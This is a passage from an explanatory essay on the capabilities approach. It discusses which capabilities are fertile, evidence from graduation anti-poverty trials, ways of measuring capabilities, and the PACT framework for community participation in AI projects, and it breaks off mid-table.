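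If older people benefit only from having company, a new community centre that stands empty will not help them, however easily they could go there. Pressing them to attend would conflict with Sen and Nussbaum's view that people should choose their own functionings. It would be better to ask why they stay away, since the buses may stop too early or the activities may not interest them. Some people will still prefer to be alone, and respecting that choice may mean accepting a smaller benefit.

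### The organising role of practical reason and affiliation

Nussbaum describes two capabilities on her list, practical reason and affiliation, as "architectonic" because they organise the other capabilities and run through them. Being architectonic is different from being fertile because it does not depend on cause and effect.

A care home might feed its residents well but never let them decide what or when to eat. Nussbaum would say that the staff look after the residents as people look after infants. The residents are healthy, but their situation does not fully respect their dignity. Having a say in one's own diet is part of being nourished with dignity, not a result of it. Practical reason also organises the other capabilities, because planning a life means choosing among them and deciding which come first.

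Affiliation is part of the other capabilities in a similar way. In Nussbaum's view, a policy that creates jobs is inadequate if it ignores how people treat one another at work, and so is health care that leaves patients no privacy. Affiliation also organises the other capabilities, since people have to work out public policy together, and their families, friendships and political groups shape how they do it.

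Wolff and de-Shalit similarly distinguish the effects of an advantage from what is part of the advantage itself. Educated people earn more because of how a society arranges its jobs, and in a different society they might not. But Wolff and de-Shalit think that fulfilment is part of being an educated person, and that a world in which education had no bearing on fulfilment would hardly be human. The example is debatable, because many well-educated people feel unfulfilled.

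The two kinds of claim also need different support. To find out whether choosing their own meals makes residents healthier, a researcher would have to compare residents who choose with similar residents who do not. But if the choice made no difference to anyone's health, Nussbaum could still hold that residents ought to have it, because her reason is moral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the approach as a normative theory that does not itself explain poverty or well-being, although its concepts can be used in explanations. A claim that a capability is fertile is an explanation of this kind, so it needs evidence from outside the approach.

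Because affiliation plays both roles, an evaluator can easily count it twice. If a clinic's staff treat patients with respect, that is part of good care, and the evaluator should not count it again as a separate benefit. But if patients return for later appointments because they trust the staff, and recover sooner as a result, the evaluator should count this as a further effect.

### Which capabilities may be fertile

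Nussbaum and Wolff and de-Shalit agree on some of the candidates, but the evidence for them varies a good deal.

| Candidate | Who proposes or discusses it | Support offered |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation, including having friends | Wolff and de-Shalit; Nussbaum finds it plausible | Interviews, and studies of survival, depression and neighbourhood decline |
| Education | Wolff and de-Shalit; Nussbaum | Links with employment and health; the barriers facing women in India who cannot read |
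| Soft skills | Wolff and de-Shalit | Interviews, many of them with social workers |
| Workers' control over their workplace | Wolff and de-Shalit, discussing the work of Richard Wilkinson | Research on status and health, but very little on large-scale worker control |
| Self-control | de-Shalit and Wolff | A growing number of arguments by others |
| Access to credit | Nussbaum | Vasanti's case |
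| Owning land | Nussbaum | An argument that it can give women a way out, protection from violence and higher status |

Affiliation has the most evidence behind it. One Israeli study followed people who were 70 in 1990. By 2002, 61% of those who had felt lonely had died, compared with 29% of those who had not. The gap is large, but illness can cause loneliness as well as result from it. Orit Nuttman-Shwartz and Rachel Dekel interviewed about 180 people in a town and a kibbutz near Gaza that were under missile attack. Some became depressed and others came to see themselves as stronger. Whether they had felt attached to their community was the only factor that predicted the outcome.

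Slum clearance in Britain shows what can happen when people lose these ties. Wolff told Berges that residents who moved into tower blocks in the 1960s and 1970s mostly gained better heating, sanitation and kitchens. But the move also broke up communities, and he links it to loneliness, ill health and dependence on alcohol and drugs. A formerly homeless man told Wolff and de-Shalit that his family lost its home and work after the government cleared the London slum where he grew up. He blamed the collapse of the community, though one family's history cannot rule out other causes.

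In 2007 Wolff and de-Shalit concluded that there was strong evidence that affiliation was very fertile. In 2013 they wrote that they had "speculated" that it would be. The later wording fits the evidence better, since most of the evidence consists of correlations and personal accounts.

Education is a more complicated case. In Israel in 2002, unemployment was 14.3% among people with up to four years of schooling and 4.5% among those with at least 16. Giving everyone 16 years of schooling would not necessarily bring unemployment down to 4.5%. Education is partly what economists call a positional good, because its value to one person depends on how many others have it. If everyone had a degree, employers would choose between applicants in some other way. But being able to read the label on a medicine is just as useful when the neighbours can read it too. Wolff and de-Shalit conclude that a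 lack of education is always corrosive, but that how fertile education is depends on the circumstances.

They reach a similar view about income, which is a resource and not a functioning. They accept that severe poverty is corrosive but doubt that extra money beyond the basics does much to secure other things. They rely partly on the researcher Susan Mayer's estimate of the effects of doubling the average income of the poorest fifth of US families from $10,000 to $20,000 in 1992 dollars. The overall US high-school dropout rate would fall from 17.3% to 16.1%, and average schooling would rise from 12.80 years to 12.83.

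Wolff and de-Shalit find this unpromising, but national averages understate the effect. If the poorest fifth of families have about a fifth of the children, and only those children are affected, an overall fall of 1.2 points means a fall of about 6 points among them. That is modest for so much money, but not negligible. The gain in schooling, about 0.15 years per child, is still small.

Wolff and de-Shalit think it is generally easier to show that a disadvantage is corrosive than that a functioning is fertile. Wilkinson, for example, presents a great deal of evidence that low status and a lack of friends damage health, but much less evidence about what would repair the damage. His main proposal is that employees should own more than half of the businesses they work for, and nobody knows how that would affect a whole economy.

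### Why fertility depends on context

Credit was useful to Vasanti because she could sew and people wanted her work. A woman without a trade or customers could have taken the same loan and ended up in debt with no benefit. Land can give a woman a way out only if she can own and keep it, and India's Hindu property code did not give women equal shares in agricultural land until 2005. Soft skills make less difference where officials follow strict rules and nobody can get better treatment by knowing whom to ask.

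Wolff and de-Shalit found some differences between Britain and Israel and expect to find others between cultural groups within each country. The idea of conversion factors would lead us to expect such differences. If people differ in how far they can turn a bicycle into mobility, they will also differ in how far they can turn mobility into a job.

Anyone who claims that a capability is fertile should therefore specify for whom, where, and which other capabilities it helps to secure. In the invented advice service described earlier, better information leads to better health care for Asha, who lives near a clinic, but does much less for Chipo, who cannot reach one.

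## Testing and measuring whether a capability is fertile

Wolff told Berges that social scientists would have to find out which capabilities are fertile. He and de-Shalit did not design the 98 interviews behind *Disadvantage* to answer that question. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that the interviews produced no statistically significant results, because Wolff and de-Shalit wanted people to reflect freely and did not ask everyone a fixed set of questions.

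### Why clustering is weak evidence

Disadvantages tend to cluster on the same people. Something else may cause all of them, so the clustering alone does not show that one disadvantage causes the rest.

Suppose 100 people live in a remote village with no clinic and a poor school, and another 100 live in a town with a good clinic and a good school. In the village, 60% of people cannot read and 60% are in poor health. In the town, both figures are 20%. Within each place, people who cannot read are no more likely to be in poor health than those who can.

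| | Village | Town | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot read, poor health | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Cannot read, good health | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Can read, poor health | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Can read, good health | 16 | 64 | 80 |

Suppose 80 of 200 people are in poor health because of where they live, so teaching everyone to read would leave the same 80 in poor health. Literacy would still look fertile in a survey of all 200, because half of those who cannot read are in poor health (40 of 80), compared with a third of those who can (40 of 120).

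A researcher who knew where people lived could compare villagers with other villagers, and the difference would disappear. But few surveys cover every possible common cause. Causation can also run the other way, as when illness keeps a child out of school.

Wolff thinks governments should "decluster" disadvantage, so that the same people are no longer at the bottom in everything. Spending money on a disadvantage that accompanies the others without causing them will not achieve this.

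### What a good test requires

A better test changes one capability for some people but not for similar people, then follows both groups. If a lottery decides who gets a reading course, any differences between the groups at the start, such as in health or where they live, should be due to chance. Researchers need to measure several other capabilities, since the course might help people find work but do nothing for their health. They also need to wait, because a new reader may take years to find a better job, and longer to become healthier as a result.

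The course must not affect the other capabilities directly. If it comes with a free lunch and the students' health improves, the lunch may be responsible. This condition is hard to meet, since organisations that help poor people usually try to help them in several ways at once. (Trials of AI systems, which later sections cover, have to meet the same conditions.)

Researchers can sometimes test one link in a chain. In *Does Poverty Change Labor Supply?*, Banerjee, Karlan and colleagues (2020) combined a randomised anti-poverty programme in northern Ghana with a bag-making business that the researchers ran, so they could observe how people with more income worked. Higher income did not lead people to work less, and the results fitted a model in which it makes people more productive, physically or psychologically. This is evidence only for a link from income to work.

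### A simple model of direct and indirect effects

If researchers had tested every link between literacy, work and health, they could estimate the total effect of improving one of them, including its indirect effects through the others. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the method. Each column gives the direct effects of one more unit of the capability named at the top.

| Direct effect on | of literacy | of work | of health |
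|---|---|---|---|
| Literacy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Work | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Health | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |

Call this matrix A. One unit of literacy directly adds 0.4 to work and 0.2 to health. The extra work then adds 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 to health, and the extra health adds 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 to work. These gains have further effects, which get smaller each time. Adding up all the rounds gives

I + A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹

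Here I is the identity matrix, which stands for the original gains. The sum is finite only if the feedback dies out. In this example the only loop runs from work to health and back. Each trip around it multiplies a gain by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so the feedback dies out quickly. If that product were 1 or more, the total gain would grow without limit and the formula would not work.

| One more unit of | adds to work | adds to health | Total for the other two |
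|---|---|---|---|
| Literacy | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.81 |
| Work | – | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Health | 0.21 | – | 0.21 |

Literacy is easily the most fertile of the three. If employers stopped hiring women for any job that requires reading but still hired them for manual work, the direct effect of literacy on work would fall to 0 for women. Literacy would still make them healthier, which would help them get manual jobs, but one unit would add only about 0.26 to the other two, less than the 0.32 for work. If employers refused to hire women at all, health could not help them get work either, and literacy would add just 0.20, all of it to health.

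### Where the model fails

In the model, each effect is proportional to its cause and does not depend on what else a person has. This assumption fails when an input is necessary. Suppose a job in town requires both reading and a way to get there. Of 100 people, 60 can read, 50 have transport and 30 have both, so only 30 could take the job.

If a job requires both reading and transport, some people may need help with both before they can take it. In a group where 40 people cannot read and 50 lack transport, including 20 who lack both, teaching the 40 to read would bring the job within reach of only 20 of them, because the other 20 have no transport. Giving transport to the 50 who lack it would help only 30, because the other 20 cannot read. Doing both would help 70 people, not the 50 suggested by adding these results, because testing each measure separately misses the 20 who need both.

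The totals in the model also depend on weights. Adding 0.47 for work to 0.34 for health treats a unit of each as equal in value. Nussbaum does not allow such trade-offs below the threshold. The units are also arbitrary, since doubling the size of a unit of health would halve every figure for gains in health without changing anyone's health.

Reporting the effects on each capability separately is therefore better. A reader can then see that literacy helps both work and health without having to accept a weighting of one against the other. If one project does more for work and another does more for health, the figures alone won't show which project is better.

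### Trials of a combined anti-poverty programme

Some of the best evidence on these questions comes from the "Graduation" programme, which the Bangladeshi NGO BRAC designed for the poorest households in a village. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2015), in *A multifaceted program causes lasting progress for the very poor*, tested versions of it in a study of 10,495 households in Ethiopia, Ghana, Honduras, India, Pakistan and Peru. They randomly chose which eligible households to offer the programme to.

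Each household that accepted the offer received an asset it could use to earn a living, usually livestock, and training in how to look after it. Field workers visited for up to two years to coach the family, and in most places the programme also provided a savings account and some food or cash to live on at first. It also included some health education or services.

Two other studies followed households from these trials for longer. Banerjee, Duflo and Sharma (2020), in *Long-term Effects of the Targeting the Ultra Poor Program*, studied the 978 households in West Bengal, India, for ten years. Barker, Karlan and colleagues (2023), in *The Fading Treatment Effects of a Multi-Faceted Asset-Transfer Program in Ethiopia*, studied 925 Ethiopian households for seven years.

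The table gives the effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely households or people differ from one another. Brackets mark results that could be due to chance (at the 5% level, after correcting for the number of outcomes tested).

| | Six countries, 2 years | Six countries, 3 years | West Bengal, 10 years | Ethiopia, 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption per person | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.58 | (0.17) |
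| Assets | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Income and revenues | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.26 | (0.24) |
| Food security | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | (0.04) |
| Physical health | (0.03) | (0.03) | 0.19 | no clear effect |
| Mental health | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.20 | no clear effect |
| Women's empowerment | 0.05 | (0.02) | not measured | no clear effect |

The studies did not all calculate standard deviations in the same way, so small differences between columns mean little. In the six countries, the gain in consumption after two years was about 5%.

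After three years, households in the six countries had kept most of their economic gains, and adults' mental health was slightly better. But there was no clear benefit to physical health, and the small gain in women's empowerment had faded. This supports Nussbaum's objection to treating the family as a unit.

Averages also don't show who gained. After three years, the programme's effect on assets was more than ten times as large at the 90th percentile as at the 10th. If the goal is to bring each person up to a threshold, the effect at the 10th percentile may matter more.

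These results cannot show that any one capability is fertile, because the programme changed several capabilities at once. Better mental health might have come from higher income, from the coaching, or from the feeling that somebody cared. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues say that they tested whether the whole package was sufficient, not whether each part was necessary.

### What happened later

The West Bengal study shows why long follow-ups matter. The programme's effect on physical health was 0.06 standard deviations after 18 months and an uncertain 0.03 after three years, but it rose to 0.13 after seven years and 0.19 after ten. Researchers who stopped at three years would have concluded that the programme did little for physical health.

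The timing of the gains is some evidence of fertility. Bandhan, the organisation that ran the programme, stopped working with nearly all the households after 18 months, so its staff did not directly cause the later gains. Higher income may have paid for better food and care, although households may also have retained what they learned in the health training.

At first, the households' extra income came from the livestock. By the third year they were also earning more from small businesses, and by the seventh they were earning more in wages, largely because family members who migrated for work sent home more money. After ten years, migrants from these households spent about 25 more days away than other migrants and were less likely to go to Kolkata, the nearest big city, which suggests that they travelled further.

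Banerjee, Duflo and Sharma think these families may have been better informed, more confident, or better able to afford the journey. Wages were rising in India at the time, so migrants could find good jobs. The same livestock might have led to much less in a stagnant economy.

In Ethiopia, the programme raised assets by 0.95 standard deviations after two and three years, far more than in West Bengal, but the effect had fallen to 0.43 after seven. It fell because the comparison households caught up, not because the households that received the programme became poorer. The share of comparison households in which everyone got enough food every day rose from 34% before the programme to 83%. Barker and colleagues conclude that the programme sped up progress that most households would have made anyway.

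There was never a clear effect on physical health, mental health or women's decision-making, even when the economic gains were largest. Small effects may have gone undetected, but the contrast with West Bengal suggests that more wealth does not reliably lead to better health.

*UPG Endures After 17 Years* (Sulaiman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports on the households in BRAC's original trial in Bangladesh 17 years after it began, when the children were between 16 and 33. The study reports larger savings and later first births among girls, but little effect on what jobs the children could move into, which it attributes mainly to their limited education and skills. The comparison households also received the programme in the fourth year, so later differences are harder to interpret.

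A credit-based version of the programme in Bangladesh had different results. According to *Graduation through credit*, a randomised trial across 88 BRAC branches, the gains in income and consumption had disappeared after seven years. But households still had more savings, ate better and used more health care, and their adolescent children, especially girls, were more likely to be in school. An evaluator who looked only at income would have missed these benefits and judged the programme a failure.

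### Is there a threshold for escaping poverty?

Some economists think poor households are in a poverty trap, where a small amount of help soon wears off, but enough help carries a household past a threshold, after which it keeps getting richer. If so, the matrix model would be badly wrong, because halving the help could remove almost all of its effect.

Clare Balboni and colleagues claimed in 2022 to have found such a threshold in BRAC's data from Bangladesh, at assets worth about $504 in purchasing power, slightly more than the value of a cow. Karlan, Raswan and Udry (2026), in *The Sisyphean Pursuit of Evidence for Poverty Traps*, found no persuasive evidence of a threshold in seven similar programmes. They also reanalysed the Bangladeshi data and concluded that where households lived explained the pattern better than how much they owned. They do not rule out traps, since the samples may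 have been too small or the threshold may lie outside the range of assets they observed.

Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues suggest another possibility, a "poverty flat", where small gains last but do not lead to further growth. The matrix model predicts something similar when feedback is weak and the original gain persists. *Can simpler, cheaper poverty graduation programs still deliver?* (Leight, Gilligan and colleagues, 2026) examined a lighter programme in rural Ethiopia, with smaller transfers and less support. It found modest gains in savings and livestock income but no lasting improvement in consumption or food security. We would expect this if there were a threshold, but smaller transfers would probably have smaller effects even without one.

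### Separating the components in Ghana

The Ghanaian part of the six-country trial included extra groups that received only one component. In *Unpacking a Multi-Faceted Program to Build Sustainable Income for the Very Poor*, Banerjee, Karlan and colleagues compared households that received the full programme with households that received only four goats, and with others that received only a savings account and regular visits to collect deposits. Some other households received the programme without the deposit collection.

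After three years, the programme had raised income by about 0.19 standard deviations, mainly because more households had started or expanded businesses. The researchers detected no lasting benefit from goats alone. Households that received only goats appeared to consume more per person, but they were also smaller than the comparison households, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for household size.

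Savings accounts alone raised savings and consumption after two years, but both effects were much weaker a year later. The abstract of the published version of *Unpacking a Multi-Faceted Program* (2022) describes the effects as similar to the full programme's but short-lived.

The savings data are a real example of the problem with adding up separate effects. The programme without deposit collection roughly doubled households' savings, and deposit collection alone roughly tripled them. Together they raised savings more than fivefold, and the increase was $12.90 larger than the sum of their separate effects. People who earned more had more to deposit, so the collector's visits were more useful to them.

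These results count against the idea that owning livestock is fertile by itself for very poor households in this region. They do not show which of the other components made the difference. Households in the full programme also chose their assets from a list, while the goats-only households had no choice, and this may have affected how the two groups used their assets.

The results also don't show that an asset is always necessary. Karlan and colleagues mention a study in which a programme with strong psychological and social support, but no lump sum of cash, did about as well as the full version. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, describes a later trial in Ghana with 7,696 households in seven groups. One group receives everything except the coaching visits, at about 30% lower cost, and another is offered 12 weeks of group therapy.

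The visits are also the part that technology might replace. Banerjee, Karlan and colleagues note that some people have proposed videos and automatic text messages, which would be easier to provide on a large scale. They warn that these could fail if the benefit depends on contact with a person.

### Measuring capabilities directly

The trials mostly measured functionings and resources, such as whether everyone had enough to eat, how much the household owned and how long adults worked. In West Bengal, adults in households that had been offered the programme spent about 30 more minutes a day on productive activities after ten years, and Banerjee, Duflo and Sharma count this as an improvement. The extra work is an improvement if these people had wanted more work and could not find it. But a woman who has to look after a cow on top of everything else may have fewer real choices than before, and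 working hours alone don't show which case applies.

Surveys mostly measure functionings because they are easier to observe than capabilities. In his interview with Berges, Wolff doubted that the distinction often matters for hunger, since wealthy people who are malnourished by choice are fairly rare. So functionings are usually a reasonable guide to capabilities in cases of severe deprivation, but a worse one for opportunities that many people decline, such as paid work or standing for office.

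Researchers can also ask people directly what they are able to do. Paul Anand, Graham Hunter and colleagues did this in *The Development of Capability Indicators* (2009). They wrote more than 60 survey questions based on Nussbaum's list and put them to about 1,000 adults in Britain. Some questions were about freedom or opportunity, such as whether people felt free to decide how to live. Others were about how safe they felt walking near home or how long they expected to live. Answers from many areas of life were associated with life satisfaction.

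The survey showed that ordinary methods could collect this kind of information. But the link with life satisfaction does not show that the questions measured capabilities accurately. Life satisfaction would also be an odd test, because the capabilities approach distrusts it as a measure.

Later researchers made shorter questionnaires. Paula Lorgelly and colleagues reduced Anand's questions to 18 for evaluating public health programmes, and Judit Simon and colleagues adapted these into a 16-item version for people with mental illness. In 2012, Hareth Al-Janabi, Terry Flynn and Joanna Coast published another questionnaire, ICECAP-A, with five questions about how far a person is able to have stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment.

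Evaluators often combine the five ICECAP-A answers into a single score, using weights based on a survey of the public. The single score makes treatments easier to compare, but it brings back the problem of trading one capability against another. Anyone testing whether a capability is fertile could use the five answers separately.

People's answers about what they can do may be unreliable. A woman who has never considered leaving her village may say that she can go wherever she likes. Asking about one capability at a time also misses conflicts between capabilities, so a questionnaire would have to ask, for example, whether someone can both do paid work and care for relatives.

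It also helps to ask people why they turned an offer down. In West Bengal, 35% of the households offered the programme refused it. Some wrongly believed that Bandhan was a Christian organisation trying to convert them. In others, wives feared that their husbands would mishandle the animals and that they would lose face in the village. A survey that recorded only the refusals might have counted these women as free to take part.

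## Who decides which capabilities a project should serve

Funders can use a trial to find out whether literacy helps people find work, but not to decide whether a project should aim for literacy, health or something else. That choice depends on what matters in people's lives, and people disagree about who should make it. Nussbaum argues for a list of central capabilities, Sen for public discussion, and Bondi and colleagues for a choice by the community that the AI system will affect.

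### A fixed list or public discussion

Nussbaum thinks we cannot tell which capabilities matter from the idea of capability alone. People can develop a capacity for cruelty, which is bad, or learn to whistle "Yankee Doodle Dandy" while standing on their heads, which is harmless but unimportant. She therefore asks which freedoms are so central that a life without them would not be worthy of human dignity.

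Nussbaum admits that dignity is a vague idea, so anyone who wants to add a freedom to the list has to show how it bears on other entitlements. A wife's right to refuse sex, for example, affects her health, her emotional life and her equality as a citizen and worker. Nussbaum defends play in a similar way, pointing out that many women do a full day's paid work and then all the housework, which gets in the way of friendship, politics and health.

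Nussbaum holds that "the quality of the argument, not the number of supporters," should settle which capabilities matter. This protects people whose neighbours place little value on their freedom. She also calls her list of capabilities a proposal that others may challenge.

Sen (2005), in *Human Rights and Capabilities*, objects to "one pre-determined canonical list" of capabilities that theorists choose without public discussion. Leaving a capability off such a list gives it a weight of zero for every purpose. He does not object to lists in general, and finds Nussbaum's extremely useful for setting out minimal rights.

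In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* (2004), Sen argues against a "fixed and final" list of capabilities, which he compares to a mausoleum. One of his reasons is that lists serve different purposes. The Human Development Index, for example, covers very few capabilities because its makers had to calculate it from available statistics. Conditions also change. In 1947, newly independent India could reasonably concentrate on basic health and elementary education, but the internet has since made web access important too. Discussion can also help people notice freedoms they had overlooked. Feminist economists, for example, drew attention to freedom from fixed family roles.

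The two are closer than this suggests. Nussbaum wants a list for constitutional law and agrees that people who only want to compare countries need not settle one in advance. An AI project has neither purpose. A reading app cannot serve ten capabilities, so its designers have to select some even if they accept the whole list. They can still use the rest of the list to check which other capabilities the app might damage.

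Some critics think Nussbaum leaves too little room for democratic decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rutger Claassen replies that they misunderstand the status of her proposal, since a philosopher can put forward a list as one citizen among others. Sen has never explained in detail how the public should choose capabilities. Jansson (2016), in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, adds that Sen's procedure is not neutral, because it assumes that deliberation is valuable before anyone has deliberated about it. That is true, but the procedure assumes much less than a list of ten capabilities does.

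### What 98 interviews can establish

Wolff and de-Shalit took a middle course in *Disadvantage*. They started from Nussbaum's list and asked disadvantaged people and those who provide services to them what they thought of it. Philosophers often use a method called reflective equilibrium, in which they compare general principles with judgements about particular cases and adjust both until they fit. Wolff and de-Shalit included people outside philosophy in this process and called their version "dynamic public reflective equilibrium".

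Wolff and de-Shalit used pilot interviews to refine their questions, and a third series to check their conclusions from the second. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they added two categories to Nussbaum's list: doing good to others and living in a law-abiding way. Doing good to others matters for AI projects because their designers often think of poor people only as recipients of help. Women who use a health advice service, for example, might also want to answer their neighbours' questions.

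Interviews are good at finding such gaps. Suppose that 3% of a group care about something the list leaves out. If researchers interviewed 98 members of the group at random, and all of them mentioned everything they cared about, the chance of hearing about it at least once would be

1 − 0.97⁹⁸ ≈ 95%

For a concern that only 1% share, the chance falls to 63%. The chance is lower in real interviews, because people forget things or feel embarrassed. The sample may also not be random, and the Notre Dame reviewer notes that Wolff and de-Shalit did not state exactly how they chose their interviewees. Researchers who find people through charities and social workers, for instance, will miss those whom no service reaches.

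Someone has to argue that a concern raised in an interview is important before it goes on the list. Open-ended interviews cannot show how many people share the concern.

The reviewer for Times Higher Education doubted that a public version of reflective equilibrium would ever settle down, any more than democratic politics does. This is a bigger problem for a philosopher who wants a final theory than for a project that needs a reasonable answer for the next few years and can revise it. Wolff argues in Daily Nous' *Philosophers* that philosophers must first "learn to listen rather than talk", because people who work in a policy area often have nuanced views of it.

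### How PACT works

In their PACT framework, Bondi and colleagues have the affected community choose which capabilities to pursue and later judge the result, rather than only consulting people about a list. They present the process as a series of open-ended questions because they fear that a checklist would let weak projects win approval too easily.

Researchers begin by identifying the communities that the project will affect, often with help from local non-profit organisations. Some of the PACT team helped organise two workshops on tuberculosis in Mumbai, where health officials, non-profits and other experts pointed out many needs that AI researchers alone would have missed. Under PACT, researchers should also make every effort to include at least one member of each affected group as a partner or adviser. For the invented advice service described earlier, this would mean including Chipo,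 who cannot read, and Binta, whose husband controls her phone. Binta would need to be able to speak without him listening.

Partners should receive payment or other compensation for their time, and credit in publications if they shape the work significantly. They should also agree at the start on how the partnership could end. Bondi and colleagues want community representatives to have the same power as the designers to end the project, because otherwise researchers could ignore every objection and continue.

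They do not specify whether one representative could end the project alone. If so, a small group could protect itself, but it could also block a service that everyone else needs. If ending the project takes a majority of the representatives, the small group loses its protection.

The partners then discuss which functionings people want to achieve. Researchers can use mock-ups and storytelling, or give people diaries and cameras to record their surroundings. People may want something that doesn't require AI. Chipo's village might prefer a weekly visit from a nurse to any improvement in the software. Sometimes the two sides want incompatible things, as when designers hope to stop elephant poaching and residents think hunting elephants is acceptable. It is better to discover such a conflict early, even if the project never starts as a result.

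The next question in PACT is what the most vulnerable people would prioritize, and whether this overlaps with what others want. But people may disagree about who is most vulnerable. Wolff suggested a way to handle this in his interview with Berges. Researchers could ask many people how much weight they give to different disadvantages, then rank everyone's situation by each set of weights. If the same people come near the bottom almost every time, nobody has to decide which weights are correct. He expects this to happen often because disadvantages cluster.

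The next question is whether any of the chosen capabilities are fertile. Bondi and colleagues suggest that reading may be, because it can help people to work, associate with others and control their environment. Unlike the earlier questions, this one concerns cause and effect, so researchers cannot answer it by asking people what they want. Residents may still know a good deal about the causes. In a method called community-based system dynamics, they draw diagrams of how their problems contribute to one another. Such a diagram might show that mothers miss clinic appointments because the only bus leaves before school starts. Researchers would still have to test whether a later bus improved anyone's health.

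Finally, the community judges the project, both while it runs and when it ends, by considering whose capabilities have grown, whose have shrunk, and whether the trade-off is acceptable. Bondi and colleagues suggest feedback channels open to everyone and help from local organisations that already track outcomes such as health, but they do not endorse any particular way of measuring capabilities. Residents are the best judges of whether a service is useful to them, but their experience alone cannot show whether it reduced illness, because illness might have fallen anyway.

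Bondi and colleagues do not report a project that went through all these steps. They acknowledge that the process takes far more time and money than most AI research, in which a team may prepare a paper's experiments in only a week, whereas a field trial takes months or years.

### Is taking part in design fertile?

Bondi and colleagues also claim that participation can be fertile. People who help to design a project have some control over which opportunities it opens, and can use this control to secure other opportunities. If Chipo persuaded the designers to add spoken messages, she could get health advice without telling a neighbour about her symptoms. She might also learn how to deal with officials, and later press them for a bus. Bondi and colleagues cautiously suggest that if the most vulnerable people had such a role, AI "could plausibly act against disadvantage".

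Part of the case for participation does not depend on its effects. Sen imagines a woman, Natasha, who has decided to go out for the evening when the authorities order her to go out. She does what she would have done anyway, but she has lost the freedom to decide. Sen calls this freedom the process aspect of freedom and thinks capabilities alone cannot account for it. Crocker (2006), in *Sen and Deliberative Democracy*, similarly reads Sen as judging policies by whether they promote people's agency, not merely by the good or bad things that happen to them. So residents may be entitled to a say in a project even if the design would have been the same without them. This is a good reason to involve them, but it does not make participation fertile.

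For participation to be fertile, people must actually influence decisions, and their influence must lead to gains in other parts of their lives. In practice, their influence often seems limited. *Participatory AI* (2025) cites a 2023 analysis based on Arnstein's ladder, which ranks forms of participation by how much power they give citizens. The analysis found that most participatory AI work informs or consults people but does not share control with them. *The urban right to AI* (2026) warns that organisations can pick the suggestions they like while keeping control of the agenda. Critics call the worst cases "participation washing", which *RelAItionship Building* (2025) describes as participation that benefits designers at the participants' expense and manufactures consent for undemocratic decisions.

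Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*, seems to offer a more encouraging picture. In an atlas of 131 participatory AI projects, 39 are community-led and 26 involve co-design, while only six are public consultations. But Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions, so the atlas cannot show how common real influence is. It is more informative about when people take part:

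| Stage | Projects with documented participation |
|---|---|
| Defining the problem | 85 |
| Governance | 72 |
| Evaluation | 57 |
| Data collection | 37 |
| Deployment | 33 |
| Design | 24 |
| Training the model | 16 |
| Developing the model | 9 |

People mostly choose the capabilities a project should serve in the first stage, when they define the problem, so supporters of PACT need not worry if there is little participation in building models.

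There is much less evidence about what happens to participants afterwards. Mushkani's atlas records who took part, how and at what stage, but not what they were later able to do. It gives end dates for only 29 projects, partly because 79 are still active, so it shows little about how long participation lasts. *The urban right to AI* lists outcomes for eight initiatives. In one, speakers of African languages worked with researchers on machine translation and produced new datasets and benchmarks. This may well help other speakers of those languages, but it does not show that the contributors found better work or gained more influence elsewhere.

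PACT's claim is therefore a reasonable hypothesis with little direct evidence behind it. To test it, researchers could introduce a new service in several towns and randomly choose which of them get a residents' panel with real power over it. They would have to pay people in the other towns the same amount as panel members for some unrelated task, or the money might explain any difference. They would also need to report results for panel members separately, because a panel of 20 in a town of 5,000 gives very few people the experience of taking part, and everyone else benefits only if the panel improves the service.

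### When people ask for too little

People who have had few opportunities may ask for little because they have adapted their preferences to their circumstances. Bondi and colleagues use this point against utilitarian measures, but it is also a problem for PACT. Women whose husbands have always controlled the phone might ask an advice service for help with their children's fevers and never mention contraception.

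Sen replies that public discussion should include people from outside the community. He follows Adam Smith, who thought that we can judge our own customs only by viewing them "at a certain distance". Outsiders can be mistaken, but they may raise possibilities that nobody in the community has considered. Sen adds that supposedly foreign criticisms often match those of dissidents within the society.

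Nussbaum does not base her list of ten capabilities on existing preferences, which makes it useful as a prompt. The person running a meeting could ask about any capability that nobody had raised, such as safety at home, without deciding the answer in advance. It would also help to hold some meetings for women only, and to ask again after a few months, when people have seen what the service can do.

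Outsiders may go too far and dismiss any preference they dislike as adaptive. Sen's definition of capabilities as things people "have reason to value" leaves some room for this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three readings. A person may have reason to value something because she has concluded that it is valuable, because she would value it after proper reflection or discussion, or because it is valuable whatever she thinks. The last reading would let a designer overrule everyone in the village.

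Focusing on capabilities reduces this problem. If the service offers private advice on contraception, women who do not want it can ignore it, so the designers do not have to decide whose preferences are authentic. Some conflict remains because money spent on a private line cannot be spent on something the women did ask for.

### When a majority overrides those most affected

Bondi and colleagues warn against settling disagreements by a simple vote. A majority might favour building a heavily polluting factory beside a river, even though the people who live there would suffer badly. As in the policing example, the majority's gains do not make up for that suffering.

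A majority vote may not even produce a winner. Suppose a third of residents rank three aims in the order reading, clinic, jobs. Another third rank them clinic, jobs, reading, and the rest rank them jobs, reading, clinic. Two thirds then prefer reading to the clinic, two thirds the clinic to jobs, and two thirds jobs to reading. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can avoid every problem of this kind, though Bondi and colleagues note that people can still design systems that work well in practice.

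They recommend deliberation, in which people with different values look for decisions that all of them can reasonably accept. One tool for this is Polis, an online platform where people post short statements and vote on one another's. The software groups people who vote alike and looks for statements with support across the groups. vTaiwan, a public consultation programme in Taiwan, has used it to find common ground for new laws.

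To illustrate the difference this can make, suppose a town has 900 residents inland and 100 by the river.

| Proposal | Inland support | Riverside support | Total support |
|---|---|---|---|
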